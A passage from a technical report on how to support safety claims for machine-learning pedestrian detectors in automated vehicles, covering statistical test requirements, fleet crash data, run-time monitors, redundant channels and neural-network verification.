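|---|---|
| None | 0.002 |
| 0.0005 of uses fall outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
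| A run-time check flags about 30% of the missed signs | 0.0021 |
| A GPS check catches about half of the uses outside the intended conditions | 0.0025 |
| 0.001 of the test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

The GPS check receives numerical credit because engineers can estimate how often it will detect that the car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues give no such credit to more advanced methods that compare new images with earlier ones, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions.

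They assume the worst case for the labels, in which every wrong label hides a missed sign. They insist on including this term because, in most real projects, making the labels accurate enough to leave it out would cost far more than a team could reasonably spend. In the example, the wrong labels cancel the whole benefit of the two run-time checks.

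## How much test evidence does a performance claim need?

A detector that misses 1 encounter in 50 has a 13% chance of getting through 100 encounters without a miss. Completing 100 encounters without a miss is therefore weak evidence that a detector meets the limit of 1 miss in 1,000. We can calculate how many encounters are needed using basic statistics.

### The rule of three

Suppose the detector misses each encounter with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a run so long that a detector with a miss rate of p or worse would complete it at most 5% of the time:

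(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for rates per hour, with hours of operation in place of trials:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed | Time for 1,000 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 missed encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters | 30 hours |
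| At most 1 injury in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3.4 years |
| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340 years |

The top row is based on one critical encounter every ten hours, as in the earlier example, so the 3,000 encounters take 30,000 hours of driving. Testing the injury rate directly takes 1,000 times as long. That difference comes entirely from assuming that the driver and the other protections fail in 1 encounter in 1,000, and the team needs separate evidence for that assumption.

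The 95% describes the test, which a detector exactly at the limit would pass 1 time in 20. The probability that a detector meets the limit, given that it passed, also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test. A team that wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6, and a team that wants 99.99% has to replace it with 9.2.

### What one miss costs

If the detector misses one person in the 3,000 encounters, the team can no longer claim 1 in 1,000. The calculation must also include the chance of exactly one miss, which raises the 3 to 4.74, so the 3,000 encounters support a limit of only about 1 in 630. A test that allows one miss needs about 4,700 encounters to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

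A failure-free test is the shortest possible test, but good detectors often fail it. The table shows how a detector that really misses 1 encounter in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would do in tests of different lengths:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that this detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 46% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

To show with 99.99% confidence that their stop-sign recogniser has a failure probability of at most 0.002, Kläs and colleagues use 100,000 test images and require fewer than 149 misses. About 4,600 images without a miss would establish the same limit, but a recogniser with a true failure probability of 0.001 would pass that test only 1% of the time. In the larger test, it would miss about 100 signs and almost certainly pass.

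The team has to choose the row before testing starts. If it plans a failure-free test, sees one miss and then extends the test to 4,700 encounters, a detector at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions raise it again.

### The argument about very low failure rates

In 1993 Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software, because the tests would take too long. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They showed that an assessor who starts without a strong opinion and watches a program run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A 30,000-hour record without failures would therefore give a fleet of 1,000 cars only about an even chance of driving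 continuously for 30 hours without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

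### What driverless mileage now supports

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the miles were not free of deaths. *Data*, an article on Waymo's service in Phoenix, reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after riding into the back of a Waymo car and being hit by another vehicle. This crash has to count because the human death rate also includes crashes that the driver did not cause. With one fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, so Waymo's mileage does not yet support a claim about deaths.

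It does support a claim about serious injuries. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. Even the 95% upper limit on the rate, about 0.029 per million miles, is about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21.

Waymo had no such crash in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta and lists a reduction of 100% for each. The rule of three shows how different the evidence behind these three figures is:

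| City | Million miles | Upper limit, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the rate is clearly below the benchmark. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, and none about 15% of the time, so the clean record there is weak evidence. Austin is borderline because a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, replaces the 3 with 3.7 and raises the limit to about 0.175, just above the benchmark.

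Waymo made the comparison itself, and it also produced the peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles. That study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Insurance data are consistent with these results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers overall.

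The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison of Waymo robotaxis and human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, which it judged to be about 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that the rate was 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

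Driverless crashes injure people less often than human-driven ones partly because many driverless cars are empty. Jang (2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*) found that about half of driverless crashes in US federal data involved an empty car. Among crashes severe enough for the comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Empty cars do not explain why Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians, since a car can hurt a pedestrian whether or not anyone is inside it.

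Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, and *Data* notes that the company paused its freeway service in May 2026. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is less than 14 million hours of driving, under half of what is needed to show that a system meets a limit of 1 injury in 10 million hours.

The fleet record provides almost no evidence about the camera detector. Waymo's figures imply about 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93. Those figures measure the performance of whole cars, with all their sensors and driving software, and don't show how many people any one component missed. Another manufacturer's detector may also have a different miss rate.

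### Trials that resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the team draws its encounters from the same mix of situations the car will meet. Even then, the claim covers only the average across those situations. If 1 encounter in 50 is in low sun, a test of 3,000 contains about 60 of them, and 60 encounters without a failure support a limit of only 1 in 20 for low sun. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for low sun alone, the team would have to collect about 150,000 encounters in ordinary driving, or test specifically when the sun is low.

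Checking the mix is difficult. In *MLEAP*, a 2024 project summary for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe tests of many methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. They found the methods useful but imprecise, and all needed expert analysis to give an answer. Future use may also differ from past use. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls it an essential prerequisite that the inputs in operation fit the distribution identified during development.

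Encounters are not independent when they come in groups. Suppose the 3,000 encounters come from 100 trips of 30 each. The people encountered on one trip share the same light, streets and weather, so a detector that detects one of them will probably detect the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and the test supports a limit of only about 1 in 260. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 100, one for each trip. A test with no misses can't be used to estimate ρ, so the team has to justify the value in some other way.

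### Labels that hide failures

Wrong labels can hide a detector's misses. If the reviewers who label the 3,000 encounters overlook three pedestrians whom the detector also missed, the test records no misses, but the real limit on the miss rate is about 1 in 390. The reviewers therefore have to overlook people much less often than the detector is allowed to miss them. A second sensor can help, especially one that doesn't depend on light, because the reviewers and the camera have trouble with the same dark figures.

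Crash records have a similar weakness. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the operators' written narratives. Records of where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording and uses the contact records instead to identify the striking vehicle.

Records of human drivers' crashes are also incomplete. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and it adjusts its human benchmark for all injuries to account for this. It does not adjust its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

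### What retraining does to earlier evidence

Suppose the detector misses one person in 3,000 encounters. The developers add that image to the training set, retrain, and run the same test again without a miss. They still can't claim a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, because the new detector was trained on one of the test encounters and may miss people that the old one found. The clean result on the other 2,999 encounters is evidence, but it is weaker than the same result on a fresh test, because the developers would have kept retraining if the result had been worse.

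The more models a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one passes by chance. If a team tests 20 models that are all exactly at the limit, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Cima and colleagues accept that developers may evaluate several models on one test set, but warn that this invalidates the guarantee unless developers control it carefully.

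One way to allow for repeated attempts is to fix their number in advance. An independent tester keeps the recordings secret and tells the developers only whether a model passed. If the team allows itself 20 attempts, each must have at most a 0.25% chance of passing a model whose miss rate is at the limit, and the 3 in the rule becomes 6. A secret set of 6,000 encounters can then test 20 models, while a new set of that size for each model would take 120,000 encounters. The secret set can test fewer models if the developers see the misses.

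A team can test a new detector overnight on recordings, but it can't test driving that way, because a car that brakes differently changes what everyone else does next. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so Waymo drove about 100 million of its miles in the following six months. If a software release at the start of 2026 had changed how the cars drive, only those later miles would be direct evidence about the new version.

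Discarding all older test evidence seems too strict when the change is small. A detector retrained on 1% more images will probably perform much like the previous one. But that is a judgement made before anyone has tested the new detector, and the rule of three can't take such judgements into account.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian methods, an assessor starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over possible failure probabilities, and updates it with the test results. Critics usually object that nobody can justify a whole distribution and that its shape can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs about the failure probability, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

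Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the detector's miss rate is at most ε, and the team wants to claim that it is at most p. The least favourable prior puts all the good cases at ε, where a clean run is least likely, and all the bad cases just above p, where it is most likely. After n clean encounters, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

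For p = 1 in 1,000 and ε = 1 in 10,000, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after this many clean encounters:

| Prior belief that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,330 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs a slightly longer test than under the rule of three. The reduction in testing comes entirely from strong prior belief, and an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test. The 90% therefore needs justification. For a hand-written program, the justification might be a simple design and a long record of similar products. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) consider such knowledge hard to obtain for machine learning.

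A single miss also does more damage here. Under the least favourable prior, the component may be good enough only if its miss rate is exactly zero. One miss rules that out, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. To guarantee any confidence after a miss, the assessor has to add another assumption, such as a lowest believable miss rate.

### The 2021 reliability model

Dong and colleagues present their own model partly as a source of the missing prior knowledge. It estimates a classifier's failure probability in operation, which they define much as Burton does. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. For each cell i they estimate Opᵢ, the probability that an input in operation falls into it, and λᵢ, the share of random inputs from the cell that the classifier gets wrong. The overall failure probability is

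λ = sum of Opᵢ × λᵢ over all cells

In effect, the model surrounds each test example with many slight variations and gives more weight to the examples that are common in use. The paper's main results come from three artificial data sets in which every input is a point on a square:

| Data set | Error on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
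| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The estimates are lower than the test errors, in one case almost ten times lower. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But the estimates may also be too low, because many cells contain no labelled example, and for these the model treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the model counts the cell as entirely right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for a classifier that does very badly in some regions.

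The stated uncertainty also needs checking. For the running example, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0049, practically the same as the estimate. But the paper's own formula, which uses the square root of the variance, gives a bound of about 0.0088. The printed bound is right only if the figure in the variance column is a standard deviation.

Images need further compromises, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues compress the images with a second neural network, estimate how common each kind of image is in the compressed form, and test a random sample of cells. They tried this on handwritten digits, small photographs, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. The reliability estimates usually improved when they trained the networks to resist small disturbances.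 On the ground vehicle, the same training reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 and may have made the classifier less reliable.

The model rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the data represent real use and that the cell estimates are independent. For the pedestrian detector, the most doubtful is that images with different correct answers always differ clearly. Dong and colleagues measure the difference between two images by the pixel that changes most. A woman in a dark coat in front of a dark van may change no pixel by much, so the images with and without her could fall into the same cell.

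### Simulation and weighted sampling

A simulator can produce more encounters overnight than a test fleet meets in years. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated drives with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The system crashed 0.00416 times per mile, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the planning software the exact positions of all road users, so this crash rate does not measure perception. To test a detector, a simulator has to produce images, and the detector may miss different people in artificial images than in real ones. The team then has to compare the detector's performance on real and artificial images, using a sample of real encounters.

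Importance sampling reduces the number of trials, simulated or real, by testing difficult conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Each failure counts with the weight

weight = frequency of the condition in real use ÷ frequency in the test

Suppose low sun occurs in 1 encounter in 50, but half of the team's 3,000 test encounters have low sun. Each miss in low sun then has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04. If the detector misses 60 of the 1,500 people in low sun and nobody else, the estimated miss rate is 60 × 0.04 ÷ 3,000, or 0.0008. A random test of the same size would probably contain only two or three misses in low sun, too few for a precise estimate.

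The method depends on knowing which conditions are difficult and how often they occur. If low sun is twice as common as the team thinks, its true contribution is twice the estimate. A condition that nobody thought of gets no extra tests, and a single miss in ordinary light has a weight of 1.96, as much as 49 misses in low sun.

For very rare failures, Dong and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which estimates the failure probability in steps. If 1 in 10 random inputs brings the classifier close to an error, 1 in 10 of those brings it closer still, and so on until the sixth step reaches an error, the failure probability is 1 in a million. With 1,000 samples at each step, the estimate takes 6,000 samples, whereas simple random sampling needs millions. The tester needs a score for how close each input is to an error, and the method can miss failures that have no near-errors leading up to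 them.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. If it gave a useful figure for the detector, the team could support its claim with the training images and need fewer separate tests. One of the simplest bounds holds with probability 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

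Here n is the number of independent training images and H is the number of models that training could have produced. The bound has to hold for whichever model training produces, including one that merely memorises the images, so it gets looser as H grows.

A small network with 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each has at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln H is about 5,500. With a million images, the added term is about 0.05, so the true error is at most about five percentage points above the training error. For a network with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each, ln H is about 220 million. With the same million images, the added term is more than 10, so the theorem sets no useful limit on the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway. To bring the term down to 0.001, the developers would need about 100 trillion images.

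Sharper bounds replace the count of possible models with a measure of how complex the trained network is. Galibert and colleagues tested a selection of these bounds on aviation tasks and found them precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the parameters improve when performance on new data gets worse.

A separate test set avoids this problem because the developers finalize the model before they test it. H is then 1, and the same formula with a million images gives a term of about 0.0012 at 95% confidence, however many parameters the network has. If none of those images produces an error, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate of 0.000003, about 400 times lower.

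## Can a monitor or a second channel carry the safety claim instead of the model?

A team that can't collect enough evidence about its detector might try to make the system safe without relying on the detector. Fault-based standards apply to the parts of a system that carry safety requirements. If a fully specified, conventionally built function keeps people safe whatever the trained model outputs, the team can certify that function under IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. The model's errors can then waste time or fuel but not hurt anyone.

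The scope of the ISO/IEC technical report includes this arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions protect equipment that AI controls. It suits IEC 61508, which already separates a machine and its everyday controls from the safety-related system that guards against the hazards they create. However, the protective function has to detect when to intervene, which is difficult.

### Limits computed from trusted measurements

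Suppose a trained controller adjusts the feed and cooling of a chemical reactor to get more product from the same material. The vessel is safe up to 12 bar. Engineers calculate that the pressure can never rise faster than 0.2 bar per second and that a shutdown stops the rise within five seconds. A hand-written function that shuts the reactor down when the pressure sensor reads 11 bar can then keep the vessel safe. The safety argument covers the sensor, the logic, the valve and the calculation, and needs no evidence about training data. But the limit of 0.2 bar per second has to hold for the worst commands the controller could give, not just the ones it usually gives.

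Engineers call such a set of enforced limits a safety envelope. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) suggests similar limits for other machines. A drone must stay inside a permitted zone, which a program can check from GPS and air pressure, and a robot arm's planned path must never cross a marked safety area.

Driving has an envelope too. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety) as a physics-based model of common-sense rules for safe driving. One rule sets a minimum following distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the one in front may brake at 8 m/s², while the one behind reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s². The rear car travels 20 metres while reacting and 40 while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 35 metres. This calculation is easy to verify, but the actual gap has to come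 from the car's perception.

A backup controller goes further than a limit, because it takes over. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, a simple, verified controller stands by while a more capable but unverified one runs the system. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, state what the guarantee requires:

- The check on the main controller's commands never approves an unsafe one.
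- The system starts in a state from which the backup has a safe action, and that action always leads to another such state.
- The assumptions behind the check and the backup hold at that moment.

The second condition determines when to switch. At 11.9 bar the reactor's shutdown would still work perfectly, but too late.

An envelope can limit needless emergency braking. A hand-written limiter could let a camera detection alone reduce the car's speed by at most 20 km/h, which wheel sensors can measure. A false alarm at 50 km/h would then slow the car to 30 km/h instead of stopping it in front of a lorry. But the same limit would apply when the pedestrian is real. No limit on outputs helps when the model misses a pedestrian, because it then outputs an empty list of boxes, which is also the correct output for most of the road.

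### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 lets a team replace one ASIL D safety requirement with two redundant ones, assigned to separate elements, if the elements are sufficiently independent and each could meet the original requirement alone. The permitted splits are C and A, B and B, or D and QM. QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality control is enough.

To keep safety requirements off its model, a team needs the last split, which puts all of ASIL D on the conventional element. Yang and Wang propose pairing an AI component that has an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to, for example, ASIL B. Their split leaves ASIL B for the AI component, so the team still has to show that a trained model meets an integrity level. The rule also requires each element to be sufficient alone, and a monitor that only reads the detector's bounding boxes can't find a pedestrian on its own.

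### A monitor that has to see the pedestrian

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) contrasts monitors for model errors with monitors for classical software, which use fixed rules to detect hardware errors, crashes or a car leaving its design domain. To detect that the pedestrian detector missed the woman in the dark coat, a monitor has to establish that she is there. A monitor that can do this reliably is a second pedestrian detector, so the developers have to show how often it misses people.

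One option is to give the monitor an easier task. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) use a hand-written algorithm that groups lidar points into obstacles without classifying them. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so the algorithm works on geometry. They argue that a car can avoid a collision by detecting which space is occupied, whatever occupies it. Salay and Czarnecki similarly suggest specifying obstacles instead of pedestrians.

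Bansal and colleagues analysed when the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle. The condition has the form

height ≥ a × distance + b

where a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of 0.01 for a and 0.1 metres for b, the algorithm always detects an object half a metre tall within 40 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 69 km/h. If it also has to stop for objects 30 centimetres tall, the guaranteed range falls to 20 metres and the speed limit to about 46 km/h. An assessor can check every step of this, which nobody can do for the camera network.

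The method addresses a problem that has occurred in fatal crashes. Bansal and colleagues list four such crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, apparently the Tempe crash, the system ignored a pedestrian because its classification of her changed.

However, Bansal and colleagues state in the 2026 paper that the guarantee assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car. They call crossing road users an open problem, so the guarantee does not cover emergency braking for a woman who steps out from behind a van.

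The simple monitor also brakes too often, because it treats everything in its field of view as if it were in the car's path. The 2026 design reduces this by letting the monitor use the trained model's estimate of where the lanes are. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor may use learned outputs that are independent of obstacle detection, but not those that obstacle detection depends on, since one fault could then disable both the detection and the monitor. They tested the design in a simulator by suppressing the model's detections. With an obstacle in the lane, the unprotected model crashed in all ten runs, and neither monitored version crashed in any. With an obstacle in the next lane, the original monitor stopped the car in the example they show, while the new one let it finish the route.

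The experiments assume that lane detection is correct. If the model misses a person and misplaces the lane boundary, the new monitor may only release the throttle, whereas the older one would have braked. Bansal and colleagues accept a small loss of robustness in return for fewer interventions. The size of that loss depends on how often the lane detector is wrong, so the safety argument again relies on a measured error rate.

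### Monitors that read the detector's output

Yang and Wang's framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), is unrelated to the European taxonomy of the same name. Engineers write a rule about the model's inputs and outputs, and a program converts it into a small monitor. In the trial, the rule covered any object that the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. The detector had to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the object stayed in that zone.

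Yang and Wang ran a pedestrian detector through 200 simulated scenarios. In the 100 ordinary ones, the monitor raised no false alarms. In the 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector broke the requirement 31 times without giving any warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). The monitor's computing time was less than 0.1% of the detector's.

Both results come from small samples. With 29 of 31 failures caught, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of scenarios. If a scenario lasts a minute, that would allow about two needless interventions per hour, which is far too many for a system that brakes.

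In one case they describe, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor reacted because a person whom the detector had been tracking disappeared without leaving the zone. This check would not have helped the woman in the dark coat, because the detector never drew a box around her. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. A tester can apply that rule in a simulator, which has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road has no such record to check against.

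### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, checks whether an image resembles the training data. It might compare the network's internal values for a new image with those for the training images and raise an alarm if they are far apart. This seems promising because a network's own confidence is a poor warning of error. Mohseni and colleagues note that networks can be wrong with high confidence when conditions change.

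*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors can identify when a detector has missed a person, using 2,693 everyday photographs. It scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen image with a missed person as more suspicious than one without. Guessing scores 50%, and three established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs scored between 52.5% and 54.3%.

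These methods do so badly because unfamiliar images and missed people are different problems. The detector may miss a half-hidden woman even if its training set is full of parked vans, dark coats and evening light. A photograph of a camel on an empty road is unfamiliar, but it contains no people.

Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict misses. It compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and treats disagreement as a warning. This monitor scored 92.9%. With its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The miss rate in accepted images was less than half the overall rate, but it was still about 15%. Everyday photographs contain many small and crowded figures, so a driving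 detector should do better on people close to the car.

The improvement was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image too, but its results average 34.2% across six such kinds, including cartoons and sketches. The monitor also needs a second large network, which adds delay and is itself a learned component, so a team that relies on the monitor has to measure two networks.

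Out-of-distribution detection may be more useful for tracking gradual change than for judging single images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes using it to detect shifts in the overall mix of inputs and to prompt developers to retrain the model and update the safety case.

### Two channels and their common failures

A second detector running in parallel ought to catch most of what the first misses. If each detector misses a person in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and the misses are independent, both miss the same person in one encounter in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

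Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as a person almost completely hidden by a van. Both channels miss for this shared reason in 0.1 × 0.001 of encounters, or 1 in 10,000. Their remaining misses coincide in fewer than 1 in a million encounters. The pair therefore misses about 100 times as often as the independent calculation predicts, and reducing either channel's other misses would hardly help.

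Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, express this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For two channels that each fail with a small probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

They then measured ρ for pairs of networks that classify handwritten letters and small photographs. It was between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the network's architecture or the starting values of its parameters made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data helped most, but ρ stayed above 0.5. If pedestrian detectors had the same correlations, the result would be:

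| Relation between the channels' misses | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 encounter in 1,000,000 |
| 10% have a common cause | About 1 in 10,000 |
| ρ = 0.57 | About 1 in 1,750 |
| ρ = 0.74 | About 1 in 1,350 |

In the bottom row, the second network prevents only about a quarter of the misses. These figures are illustrative, because Gottschalk and colleagues used simple networks that were wrong on roughly 9% to 34% of images, and the correlation may differ for more accurate networks. They also found that errors coincided almost completely on the images where the networks were most confident. Some of these images may be mislabeled, which would count as errors for both networks, but the finding is still a reason not to treat agreement between two confident networks as proof.

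Other kinds of software also have correlated failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 versions of a program, all written by AI coding agents, on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that language models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. It concludes that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a system is.

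Different sensors should help more than different networks. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that camera-based detectors depend more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, and lidar-based ones more on speed and the pedestrian's attributes. But all did worse when less of the person was visible, so a parked van that hides part of a pedestrian remains a common cause of failure.

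Sensors can share other weaknesses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar both sometimes have trouble separating stationary objects from the background. It concludes that engineers can reduce common causes of performance insufficiencies but can't eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a calibration fault can also shift one sensor's measurements relative to another's while each sensor appears healthy.

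The team also has to decide what happens when the channels disagree. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car brakes for false alarms from both. If both have to agree, needless braking becomes rarer, but the car misses everyone that either channel misses, which could be nearly 1 person in 500.

Redundancy's apparent saving in testing is part of its appeal, but it depends on multiplying the two channels' miss rates, which the team may do only if it has shown that ρ is no larger than about 0.001. About 3,000 clean encounters support a claim of 1 miss in 1,000 for each channel, and multiplying the two would give 1 in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing that ρ is this small takes roughly as much data as testing the pair directly, here around three million encounters. The team could more easily support a joint rate of at most 1 in 10,000, by running both channels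 on the same 30,000 encounters and finding that they never both miss.

### What formal verification proves

A proof about the model itself would make the monitor less important. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output has some property for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs.

For example, the neuron from the discussion of code coverage outputs 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. If x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 2 and 3, then 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 is at most 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. This calculation proves that the output is zero for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

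Once a program fixes which neurons in a network pass on their sum and which output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic that it can check exactly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex, a tool Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when it has to.

They applied it to 45 networks of 300 neurons each, built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The inputs are five numbers that describe the two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, so engineers can write requirements such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, never advise that the way is clear". A proof of this requirement covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated range, which makes it far stronger evidence than any test.

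Verification has advanced since then, though large networks remain difficult. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems. The problem sets still include ACAS Xu, along with VGG-16, a photograph classifier with well over 100 million parameters. The winning tool calculates bounds on each layer's values, much as in the single-neuron example, and divides the problem when the bounds are too loose. A tool can attempt a network as large as VGG-16 without proving everything about it, and the organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. Bansal and colleagues think the techniques can't scale to the large networks in current driving software.

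Faster tools would not remove the main difficulty with images. The property usually proved for image networks is local robustness, which means the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. If the detector finds the woman in a photograph, a proof of local robustness would show that faint noise can't make it miss her. If she takes one step to the left, many pixels change by much more than that amount, and the proof no longer applies.

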